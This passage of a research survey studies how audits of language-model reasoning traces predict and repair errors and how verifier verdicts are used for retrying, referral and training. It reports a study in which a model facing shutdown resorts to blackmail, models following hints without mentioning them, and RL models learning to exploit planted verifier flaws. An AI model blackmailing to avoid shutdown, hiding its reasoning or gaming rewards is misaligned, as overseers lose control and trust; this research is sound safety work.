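Gorbett and colleagues use a related check that needs no labels. They give a model two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An auditor can test a verifier the same way, with a step and its opposite, as long as the evidence doesn't contradict itself. This check misses a verifier that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

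Comparing verifiers from different model families requires separating favouritism towards a verifier's own family from overall strictness. Suppose verifier A passes 40% of the wrong attempts from family A and 25% of those from family B, while verifier B passes 30% of family A's and 35% of family B's. Verifier A's pass rate is then 10 points higher than verifier B's on family A's wrong attempts and 10 points lower on family B's. If one verifier were simply stricter, it would pass fewer wrong attempts from both families, so this pattern suggests that each verifier favours its own family.

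The answer-only check is harder to beat than the question-only baseline because it can distinguish between attempts that gave different answers to the same problem. An audit that predicts correctness no better than the answer-only check may still help someone find faults, if it catches the planted steps. But the answer-only check would predict correctness at least as well, with one short call instead of a separate check for every step.

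## Testing whether support causes correct answers

An audit may predict which attempts are right by judging their steps, even if repairing unsupported steps would not produce any more correct answers. To find out whether support causes correctness, researchers have to change how well the steps are supported and see whether accuracy changes.

Difficulty and model ability affect both support and correctness. Comparing attempts by one model at one problem holds both constant, but the attempts can still differ in other ways. For example, in one attempt at the bridge question, the model might misread 1954 as 1945 before it writes anything, which could cause both an unsupported step 2 and a wrong answer. Rewriting step 2 would then help only if the model used that step to reach its answer.

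The passages can affect the answer through the written steps or without them, and both can happen in the same attempt. There are therefore three effects to test separately:

- **Evidence on a step:** if someone changes the vote in passage B to 1960, does step 2 change?
- **A step on the answer:** if someone changes step 2 and leaves the passages alone, does the answer change?
- **Repair on accuracy:** if the model rewrites its flagged steps on many problems, does it get more answers right?

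Even if evidence affects steps and steps affect answers, repairing the flagged steps might not improve accuracy. The model might rewrite them badly, or the answer might not depend on most of them.

### Changing the evidence

In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) used 50 puzzles from ProntoQA to test how evidence affects reasoning steps. The puzzles use invented categories and come with a proof that shows which premises each step needs. Nakamura replaced a word in the premises with a new invented word, ran GPT-4o again and checked whether each step's conclusion changed. This test changes what the answering model reads, whereas the redaction test in Karim and colleagues' audit hides evidence from the verifier.

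The test found all 150 cases in which a premise supplies the key word in a step's conclusion. It missed 33 other dependencies and reported 39 that the proofs don't contain, which gives an F1 of 0.806. Most of the 39 arose because GPT-4o's output varied slightly between runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

In 33 of the 50 problems (66%), GPT-4o gave the correct answer, but at least one reasoning step stayed the same when Nakamura changed a premise that step needed. An earlier workshop version of the paper reported this figure as 28% and an F1 of 0.783. Nakamura revised both figures after correcting errors in how the test replaced words and matched steps to the proofs.

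All 33 cases that Nakamura calls "right answer, wrong reasoning" come from a blind spot in the test, which the paper documents. One step reads "Since bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus, Stella is a bunkus." If "bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" in every premise, the argument still works, so sound reasoning still leads to the conclusion that Stella is a bunkus. When Nakamura changed the word only in the premise about Stella, which breaks the argument, the test did detect the dependency.

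With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of such problems rose to 49 of 50, because that model restates the premises in the same way almost every time. The share therefore depends heavily on writing style and doesn't measure how often models reason badly. The study shows that GPT-4o's steps respond to the premises that determine their conclusions, at least on simple puzzles. But GPT-4o answered all 50 problems correctly, so the results can't show whether responding to those premises makes an answer more likely to be right.

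### When the model settles on an answer

A step can respond to the evidence and still have no effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer by that point.

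On average, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied widely by task, from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on logic puzzles to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

A step can count as a mismatch even if the answer depended on it. By the end of step 3 of the bridge trace, the model has written both 1931 and 1956, so it may already have computed 25 internally. Step 3 would then be a mismatch because the trace hasn't yet stated 25. The measure tracks only the probability of the *correct* answer, so it can't show when a model arrived at a wrong one.

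Changing the text gives stronger evidence. In 58% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the internal signal barely changed during the step, which suggests that the model's answer was already fixed. In the clearest examples, they replaced the step with text from another trace. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Replacing other steps in the same traces lowered accuracy by about 2 points more.

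The exception was logic puzzles, where replacing these apparently unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, perhaps because each step depends closely on the one before.

If an audit flags a step that the answer doesn't depend on, repairing that step may help the trace pass but probably won't change the answer. The trace as a whole can still be useful. One 32-billion-parameter model answered 98.3% of the planning questions correctly, even though the two signals agreed on only 33% of its steps. Across the models and tasks that Li and colleagues compared, writing out the reasoning tended to help most where agreement was lowest, but the planning task accounts for much of that pattern.

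*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) used a different test of whether a trace describes what the model does. A program converted the arithmetic in a trace into a formula, changed one number in the question and calculated the answer the trace implied for the changed question. The model then answered the changed question.

In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model, LLaMA-2 7B, started by multiplying 16 by 3 and got $82 instead of $18. When the price was changed to $5, its steps implied $205, but it answered $450. Across 847 traces, the original answer was right 61% of the time when the model's new answer matched the one its steps implied, and 20% of the time when it didn't.

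A match is therefore a good sign that the original answer is correct, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong. The model answered only 29% of the changed questions correctly, and its answers contradicted 46% of the traces whose original answers were correct. This comparison also used only one original trace per question, so differences in question difficulty could explain part of the gap.

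### Editing, deleting and resampling a step

The simplest way to test a step is to edit it and let the model continue, as in the earlier example of changing the vote in step 2 to 1960. If the model still answers 25, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have looked at passage B again and corrected the error.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that the effect of inserting text into a model's reasoning depends heavily on where the text comes from. In their fictional scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and may respond with blackmail. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences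 with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point in its own trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

Deleting a sentence has a different weakness, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the content stayed out of the trace, then compared the model's final decisions. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decisions more than sentences about self-preservation, which were easy to remove and made almost no difference.

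| Change to the trace | What a different answer suggests | Why the answer might stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the step | The model used the new text | The step doesn't matter, or the model ignored or corrected the edit |
| Delete the step | The model needed something in it | The step doesn't matter, or the model wrote its content again later |
| Resample from that step many times and keep its content out | The content affects the answer, although other text may have changed with it | The content has little effect, or there were too few samples to detect one |

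Resampling is the most informative of the three but takes the most compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations per sentence in their blackmail experiments. The decisions in those experiments had no answer key, so the effect sizes may not carry over to questions with right answers.

Another of their experiments shows that a trace can influence the answer without revealing why the model chose it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong option. They chose 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and pasted progressively longer parts of each into the same question without the hint. The longer the pasted part, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The written steps therefore carried the hint's influence, and usually no single sentence was responsible for it. Repairing one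 flagged step may do little to correct this kind of bias.

### Continuing or starting again

Repair keeps part of the old trace, so it makes sense only if continuing from that part works better than starting over. Bulut tested this with two small models on 89 maths problems (178 problem-model pairs). He cut each trace at several points, sampled four continuations from each point and compared their success with that of fresh attempts using the same total number of tokens.

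Only 1 of the 178 cases met Bulut's strict criteria for a partial trace that helped the model more than a fresh start could. Continuations of the trace had to succeed at least 75% of the time and beat fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points, on a problem that fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens couldn't reliably solve. However, 84 of the cases stayed unsolved and the model could solve another 43 almost from the first word, which leaves 51 in which a partial trace had much chance to make a difference.

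In the nine cases that allowed an exact comparison at the same total number of tokens, continuing a partial trace beat restarting every time, by a median of 31 points. This comparison favours continuing, because Bulut chose the cases from traces whose late continuations had already done well. Fresh attempts usually caught up when given more tokens, so the existing reasoning mostly saved tokens and seldom led to an answer that fresh attempts couldn't reach.

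The two models also failed in different ways. Excluding problems that the models could solve almost immediately, one model solved 0% from scratch with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. The other stayed at about 10% to 12%. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes failures caused by unlucky sampling from those that persist however often the model tries again. If most failures are caused by unlucky sampling, a repair method may look successful even though any second attempt would have worked.

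### Repairing flagged traces

*VeriCoT* includes a repair experiment. When a trace failed the logic-based audit, the model received the audit's findings and revised its reasoning. The audit then checked the new trace.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 45.2% → 60.1% | 25.3% → 33.4% | 15.2% → 25.2% |
| Answer accuracy | 75.8% → 74.1% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
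| Accuracy among initially flagged traces (derived) | 60.8% → 57.7% | 80.5% → 81.3% | 78.8% → 80.4% |

The derived row assumes that traces which passed the first time kept their answers, since the model revised only the failures.

Many more traces passed the audit, but accuracy hardly changed. There were about 7 fewer correct answers out of 400 on ProofWriter, 2 more out of 340 on BioASQ and 5 more out of 367 on SARA. The paper also tested other versions of the audit and two rival methods in the same way, and none raised accuracy on ProofWriter.

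Even a large gain would not have shown that repairing unsupported steps caused it, because the experiment has no comparison group. The model might have done just as well on a second attempt without the audit's findings. Telling the model that its trace had failed might also have led it to change its answer, regardless of which step the audit flagged.

The rise in the pass rate needs a control too. The audit uses a language model to translate steps and find premises, so it may give the same trace a different verdict on a second run. If a quarter of the flagged ProofWriter traces passed when checked again without changes, the pass rate would rise by 13.7 points, compared with the actual rise of 14.9.

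**Repair can also spoil correct answers.** Let *R* be the share of wrong flagged answers that revision corrects, and *D* the share of right flagged answers that it spoils. From a condition that Hegde derives, accuracy improves only if:

*R*/*D* > right answers among flagged traces / wrong answers among flagged traces

On ProofWriter, 60.8% of flagged answers were right and 39.2% were wrong, so to raise accuracy, revision had to correct wrong answers at more than 1.6 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong. The required ratio was higher on SARA (3.7) and BioASQ (4.1) because a larger share of their flagged answers were already right.

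Hegde measured both rates for LLaMA-2 7B on grade-school maths. A detector flagged 540 of the model's 1,319 answers, and 473 of those flagged were wrong and 67 were right. The model then tried the flagged problems again, using worked examples chosen to match a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. It corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12%) but replaced 50 of the right ones (75%) with wrong answers, for a net gain of 8 correct answers.

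The same study includes a comparison close to the one *VeriCoT* lacks. On 1,068 problems the model had got wrong, retries guided by a diagnosis of the type of failure succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% for retries without one. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.010), so the diagnosis seems to have helped a little.

This comparison does not directly test a support audit, because the diagnosis named a type of failure rather than an unsupported step. The diagnosis was also almost always right in this comparison, but only 59% of the time on the test questions. Every original answer was wrong, so the comparison does not measure the harm that retries do to correct answers.

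Hegde also explains why repair was difficult. In two-thirds of the failures, every equation was true and the mistake was elsewhere, often in the choice of what to calculate, as in the egg problem. At most 16% began correctly and then included a false equation. Repairing the rest meant solving the problem again from the start. A stronger model's mistakes may more often be isolated slips, which would be easier to repair.

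### Restating the fact the model needs

Karim and colleagues improved accuracy far more without using audit verdicts. In their lookup task with 1,024 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 prompts right. When they restated the correct value every 128 tokens in the text before the question, the model got 399 right.

The original prompt already contained the value, so the model had failed to use information it had. A probe supports this explanation. In a version with 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value from the model's activations in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing.

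The experiment shows that easier access to a fact can produce correct answers, but it doesn't show that acting on audit flags can. The researchers added the reminder to every prompt, regardless of what an audit would have found. They also knew which fact the model needed, and on this task that fact is the answer. A real audit can reveal that a step lacks support, but it may not reveal which fact is missing.

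It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the reminders' content. Karim and colleagues describe two suitable controls, one that inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that states the wrong value, but report results for neither. In a more natural task based on notes, reminders raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 33% to 100% even without filler text, so shortening the distance to the fact can't fully explain the effect.

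Reminders also failed in some settings. On a harder lookup task with 2,048 tokens of filler, they raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%, because the model often no longer answered with any of the possible values. In the reading-comprehension test, the published pass rates and accuracies imply that about 66% of answers were right without repeated information and 65% with it.

### A randomised test of repair

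A direct test would start with traces that the audit has flagged, whether their answers are right or wrong, and assign each one at random to one of three arms:

- **Repair the flagged step.** The model sees its trace up to that step, rewrites the step using the evidence, and continues to a new answer.
- **Repair a random step.** The model follows the same instructions for a step that the audit accepted.
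- **Resample.** The model starts again from the question, at the same cost as a repair.

Randomisation balances difficulty and model ability across the arms on average, so neither needs statistical adjustment. The other details should make the arms differ only in the factor being tested.

Both kinds of repair should use the same neutral instructions, because telling the model that a sound step is faulty could make it spoil a good trace. The instructions should also leave out the verifier's explanation, because a verifier that has solved the problem might reveal the answer.

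The random step should come from about the same place in the trace as the flagged one, because repairing step 2 of a ten-step trace means rewriting nearly all of it, while repairing step 9 changes very little. If the audit flags several steps, the earliest is a sensible one to repair, since its error may have carried over into the later ones.

Each condition in the test should get the same token budget, which should cover everything the model reads and writes after the flag. If the budget allows several fresh attempts, a majority vote can choose between their answers. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right would require the answer key, which a real user doesn't have.

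The person or program that grades the answers shouldn't have information about which arm produced them. Attempts that end without an answer should count as wrong in their assigned arm, because leaving them out could make the arms unequal again.

Running the audit a second time on the unrevised traces would also show how much of any rise in the pass rate comes from inconsistent verdicts.

The number of problems needed depends on the size of the effect. The table assumes one trace per problem, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level.

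| Accuracy in the two arms being compared | Problems needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 80.0% and 81.4%, as on SARA before and after repair | about 12,500 |

Three arms of 356 traces each require 1,068 flagged traces. If the audit flags 40% of traces, the researchers would need to start with about 2,670 problems. If they compare flagged-step repair with both other arms and tighten the significance level to allow for two tests, they would need about 432 traces per arm.

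A language model can start from the same trace many times, so each flagged trace could go through all three arms. If two arms gave different results on 30% of traces, about 233 traces would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between them.

Suppose 60% of the flagged answers were right to begin with. These are some of the patterns that could follow:

| Repair flagged step | Repair random step | Resample | Likely explanation |
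|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% | Repairing the steps that the audit flags causes more correct answers |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Revising the trace helps, but it doesn't matter which step the audit flagged |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | Repairing the flagged step helps, but no more than a fresh attempt |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Any second attempt helps |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | The old trace holds the model back, so it is better to start again |
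| 60% | 60% | 60% | The answers don't depend on these steps, the repairs are poor, or the problems are too hard |

Editing the same steps and checking whether the answers change could help distinguish the explanations in the last row. If edits change the answers but repairs don't improve them, the steps affect the answers and the repairs are probably flawed.

Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that support itself causes correct answers, because a repair can change either a step's citation or its claim. If step 2 of the bridge trace cites passage D instead of passage B, correcting the citation gives the step support but leaves the answer at 25. If the step misdates the vote to 1945, correcting the year can change the answer. Reporting these two kinds of repair separately would show whether the gain comes from better citations or from more accurate claims.

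### When prediction is enough

A flag can be a good reason to doubt an answer even if repairing the flagged step wouldn't improve the answer, because the flag may indicate that the problem is hard or that the model misread something early on. Someone deciding which answers about a contract to check by hand needs flagged answers to be wrong more often than passed ones, but doesn't need to know why. That difference does have to hold for the system they are using and the kind of question they are asking.

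Hegde reports that, on a development set of 400 questions, retrying the flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it by 2.7 points. The flags helped because they identified answers that were probably wrong, so a retry was less likely to replace a correct answer. Hegde treats this only as supporting evidence because the same questions were used in setting up the detector.

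A check that predicts correct answers may predict them less well once people revise traces to pass it, because a revision can fix whatever caused the flag without fixing the answer. On ProofWriter, 94.1% of the traces that passed *VeriCoT*'s audit the first time had correct answers. Among those that passed only after revision, the share was about 78%, calculated from the published figures. The same calculation gives 84% on SARA, compared with 87.0% for first-time passes. On BioASQ it gives 93%, compared with 84.3% for first-time passes, but only about 28 traces there passed after revision.

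## Using verdicts to select, block or train

Recording verdicts doesn't change the answers that people receive. If a system returns only answers that pass, any wrong answers it returns are ones the audit failed to catch. Training on verdicts changes what the model writes, so it can also change the true-pass and false-pass rates.

### Retrying until a trace passes

The simplest way to act on a verdict is to let the model retry a problem until a trace passes, then return that answer. Suppose the attempts are independent and each is right with probability *A*. After each flag, the model starts again with the same chances, so the accuracy of the returned answer is simply the audit's precision on that problem. With a true-pass rate *s* and a false-pass rate *f*, this is:

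accuracy = *sA* / (*sA* + *f*(1 − *A*))

If *A* is 0.6, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, this is 0.48/0.56, or 85.7%. The number of tries isn't in the formula. It affects only how often the system returns an answer.

| Most tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 8.0% | 44.0% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 85.7% |
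| 10 | 85.7% | 14.3% | under 0.1% | 85.7% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated a limit on retrying until a verifier accepts an answer, using simple programming tasks. The verifier was each benchmark's original tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For many of these models, accuracy among passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's. The models tested are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are used.

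The formula applies to one problem at a time. Across many problems, precision measured on single attempts can be much higher than accuracy after retrying. In the earlier made-up example, where the audit detected only difficulty, its precision was 78%. If the model retries until every problem has a passing trace, accuracy is 60%, the same as without the audit, because the hard problems (which the model gets right 30% of the time) now contribute as many answers as the easy ones (90%). The audit's 36-point lift comes entirely from difficulty, so it doesn't improve accuracy after retrying.

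Differences in difficulty also explain why it can be best to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program one point, subtracted up to eight points for each wrong one, and gave zero when no program passed. Even with free computation, the best limit was often fewer than ten tries, and sometimes zero. Suppose half the problems are easy and half hard, as above, but the audit now has the same *s* of 0.8 and *f* of 0.2 on both. A passing answer is right 97% of the time on easy problems and 63% on hard ones. If a wrong answer loses two points, a passing answer to a hard problem loses 0.11 points on average. Most easy problems have a passing trace after two or three tries, so later tries are mainly on hard problems, where a pass lowers the expected score. The best limit here is four tries.

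#### What a stricter pass mark can achieve

If the audit gives a score, its designer can raise the pass mark. The ROC curve plots the true-pass rate against the false-pass rate for every mark, with the strictest marks near the origin. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this curve and the model's initial accuracy determine how accurate retrying can be on a given problem. As the mark rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the curve at the origin, which is the likelihood ratio of a pass at the strictest marks.

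Suppose two audits both have *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 at their usual pass marks. At a stricter mark, both pass 20% of right answers, but the first passes 1% of wrong answers and the second passes 5%. With *A* at 0.6, the stricter mark raises accuracy from 85.7% to 96.8% for the first audit, at an average of about eight tries per problem. For the second, accuracy stays at 85.7% while the average number of tries rises from 1.8 to 7.1.

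A verifier's good results with a few tries don't predict good results with many. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Dorner and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one gave the same accuracy when the system used little computation, but noticeably different accuracy when it used more.

Another method generates a fixed number of attempts and returns the one with the highest score. With two attempts, its accuracy on a problem is:

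accuracy = *A*² + 2*A*(1 − *A*) × AUROC

If a system makes two independent attempts at a problem and keeps the one the check scores higher, its accuracy depends on the within-problem AUROC, which is the probability that the check scores a correct attempt above an incorrect one on the same problem. If each attempt has a probability *A* = 0.6 of being correct, an AUROC of 0.8 raises accuracy to 74.4%, while an AUROC of 0.5 leaves it at 60%. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches the same limit as retrying with an ever stricter pass mark.

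Some systems use a verifier during generation to choose which partial solution to continue. This gives the verifier's mistakes more chances to affect the answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, warn that seemingly harmless errors can make standard methods of this kind fail badly.

### Several checks in a row

Requiring a trace to pass several checks may raise the limit. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if the checks make independent mistakes, each check passed multiplies the odds of a right answer by *s*/*f*. In the running example, the odds start at 1.5 and *s*/*f* is 4, so three checks give odds of 96, or 99.0% accuracy. Five checks would be enough for 99.9%.

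In practice, repeated checks often miss the same errors. Suppose a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, perhaps because the verifier misreads the same passage as the model. For the overall false-pass rate to be 20%, the other wrong answers must pass about 11% of the time. An audit of a single check would still measure a 20% false-pass rate, but further checks could not bring that rate below 10%.

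| Checks that must all pass | Accuracy, independent mistakes | Accuracy, a tenth of wrong answers always pass | Average tries in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.0% | 89.6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 99.0% | 88.4% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83.1% | 4.2 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 61.7% | 9.6 |

Another check raises accuracy only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. The third check lowers accuracy because the remaining right answers pass it 80% of the time and the remaining wrong ones 91%. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 attempts are right and 400 are wrong. After two checks, 384 right answers and 44 wrong ones remain, and 40 of those 44 always pass. The third check then removes 77 right answers but only 4 wrong ones.

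*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends Aksu's result to checks like these by letting the false-pass rate vary between wrong answers. The wrong answers that survive several checks are the ones the verifier is most likely to pass, so each new check removes a smaller share of those that remain. If some wrong answers always pass, accuracy has a ceiling below 100% even when the verifier never rejects a right answer. In the running example, that ceiling is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 93.8%.

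In Han's formula, accuracy falls as a smaller share of right answers passes every check. In the table above, these false rejections cause the whole decline after the second check. This contradicts Han's statement that when a system can retry, rejecting right answers only adds attempts.

Running the verifier twice on the same wrong answers shows how correlated its mistakes are. In the example, about 44 of the 400 wrong answers would pass both checks, compared with 16 if the mistakes were independent. The earlier formula for errors shared by two models gives a correlation of 0.44. The wrong answers must come from the system that will use the audit, because a verifier that easily catches planted errors may still miss the ones this system tends to make.

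The ceiling on accuracy is much harder to measure than the correlation. Han simulated one verifier that always passed a tenth of the wrong answers and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. The first could reach at most 91% accuracy and the second 100%, but their results looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer and differed clearly only with 50. Han has tested these methods only on simulated data.

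A more direct approach is to run the whole planned sequence of checks on labelled attempts and count how many right and wrong answers pass all of them. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) points out that these two counts give the error rate and the average number of attempts, even when the checks depend on each other.

When the correlation is high, a different kind of check is more useful than another run of the same one, but it has to use different evidence too. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose developers calculated seven published counts in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two calculations agreed on all seven, but three were wrong, one of them more than four times too high. Both programs had imported the same table of codes, which contained a misreading of the source catalogue, so only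 a check against that source could reveal the mistake.

### Accepting, rejecting or referring an answer

When retrying isn't enough, the system can block the answer or send it to a slower, more reliable check, such as an expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They assume the faster check gives a calibrated score, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.70 are right. The best policy then accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the slower check.

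Costs determine the thresholds for using, reviewing or discarding an answer. Suppose an expert review costs $5 and always shows whether the answer is correct, using a wrong answer costs $50, and discarding a correct one costs $10.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.50 | $9.50 | $5 | Accept |
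| 70% | $15.00 | $7.00 | $5 | Refer |
| 30% | $35.00 | $3.00 | $5 | Reject |

Accepting is cheapest above 90%, and rejecting is cheapest below 50%. Referral would never be cheapest if a review cost more than $8.33.

A pass-or-flag audit divides answers into only two groups, and the best way to handle each group depends on its accuracy. When the logic-based audit in *VeriCoT* was applied to logic puzzles, 94.1% of passed answers and 60.8% of flagged ones were right. At the costs above, the cheapest policy for these puzzles is to accept the passed answers and refer the flagged ones, which costs an average of $4.07 per answer, compared with $5 for referring everything. On the biomedical questions, 84.3% of passed answers and 80.5% of flagged ones were right. The cheapest policy there is to refer every answer regardless of the verdict, so the audit saves no money.

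Flagged answers can even be good enough to accept, as in Chauhan's multiple-choice test, where blocking them cut accuracy sharply.

One verifier can also be better for accepting claims and another for flagging them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares checks of whether a citation supports a scientific claim. One verifier passed 90% of supported claims but also 46% of unsupported ones. A stricter one passed 50% of supported claims and 8% of unsupported ones. If 80% of all claims are supported, then 96% of the claims the strict verifier passes are supported, compared with 89% for the lenient one. But the lenient verifier's flags are stronger evidence of a problem, because 57% of the claims it flags are unsupported, compared with 32% for the strict one.

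Expert time may be a tighter limit than money. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for finding fabricated citations, recommends tools with few false alarms when fabrications are rare and reviewers are busy. It recommends tools that catch more fabrications, even with more false alarms, when missing one is far worse than doing an extra review.

#### Confident mistakes

Sending only doubtful cases to the expert assumes that confident verdicts are usually right, but shared mistakes can make this assumption false. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on an answer. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases a shared failure raises this to 90%. Without a stronger check, the majority is wrong in 11.75% of all cases.

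The paper compares three ways of sending about 24% of cases to a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. Checking the closest votes left 9.98% of final answers wrong, worse than the 9.41% from checking cases at random. Checking unanimous votes first worked best, leaving 6.73% wrong. In this model, about 24% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, because unanimity was often a sign of the shared failure. With a milder shared failure, checking the closest votes was the best of the three.

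Answers that pass an audit also need occasional checking, for the same reason. Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that adjusts both thresholds as it runs, to keep false acceptances and false rejections near chosen rates. It refers every doubtful answer for checking, along with a small random share of those it would otherwise accept or reject. Without those random checks, a system that accepted nearly everything would almost never detect its mistakes.

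In a Sudoku test, a model filled in one digit at a time. It solved 44.2% of puzzles when every proposed digit got the thorough check, which took 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle, and 33.6% with only the quick check. With the adaptive method, it solved 43.1% using 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle. The method saved less on the hardest maths problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive. Accuracy there was 60% with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when every answer was thoroughly checked. The method also controls error rates only on average across all decisions, so they could be much higher for one type of question.

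### Training on traces that passed

A developer can also use verdicts to choose training data. *VeriCoT* tests this by training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version learned from randomly selected traces, and another learned only from traces that passed the audit, including its check on the premises.

A further stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Each pair had one passing trace and one failing trace for the same question.

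| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | ProofWriter accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | BioASQ pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random traces | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Passed traces | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Passed traces, then preference training | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

On ProofWriter, the version trained on passed traces was more accurate than the one trained on random traces, but its own traces passed slightly less often. So the gain in accuracy didn't come with better-supported reasoning, at least as this audit measures it. The gain is also uncertain, because it is about 15 of 400 questions (just under 4 points) and the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points if the two sets of answers are independent. On BioASQ the gain was about 4 of 340 questions.

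*VeriCoT* suggests that the gain came from the passed traces containing more right answers. If the training questions were like the ProofWriter test questions, about 24 of every 100 randomly selected traces had wrong answers, compared with about 6 of every 100 passed traces. The gain was smaller on BioASQ, where the audit removed few wrong answers, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

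If that is the whole explanation, a developer with an answer key could do at least as well by discarding the wrong answers directly. The audit would still be useful where no key exists. To test whether support adds any benefit, researchers could train two models only on traces with right answers, one on traces that passed the audit and the other on traces that failed it. Both sets would have the same questions and similar lengths.

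Preference training, by contrast, raised the pass rate by 4.6 points on ProofWriter and 3.9 on BioASQ, while accuracy rose 0.7 points on ProofWriter and fell 0.3 on BioASQ. On BioASQ, the derived number of wrong answers that passed rose from about 11 of 69 to 15 of 70. Those counts are too small to show a real increase, but developers should look for one after training a model to pass the check.

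### Rewarding the model for passing

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts more heavily. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the verifier rewards those that pass, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. This repeats hundreds of times, so the model has many chances to find whatever passes the verifier.

The effect of the verifier's mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. If they are random, every right answer has the same chance *s* of a reward and every wrong answer has the same chance *f*, however the model writes them. As long as *s* is larger than *f*, right answers still get more reward on average, so the model can learn from the rewards, although more slowly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on random mistakes. One group found little loss of performance with up to 40% of labels randomly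 flipped. Cai and colleagues found a larger loss, but recovered it with a correction that amounts to changing how far each training update moves the model.

A verifier's systematic mistakes depend on what the model writes, so the model can learn to cause or avoid them. Egashira and colleagues planted such mistakes in an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a verifier that made no mistakes.

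| Planted mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false rejections | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Reject right answers that use a common format | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Reject right answers written in English | Slower still, with a similar pattern of recovery |
| Pass wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Pass any response that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
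| Pass any response that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

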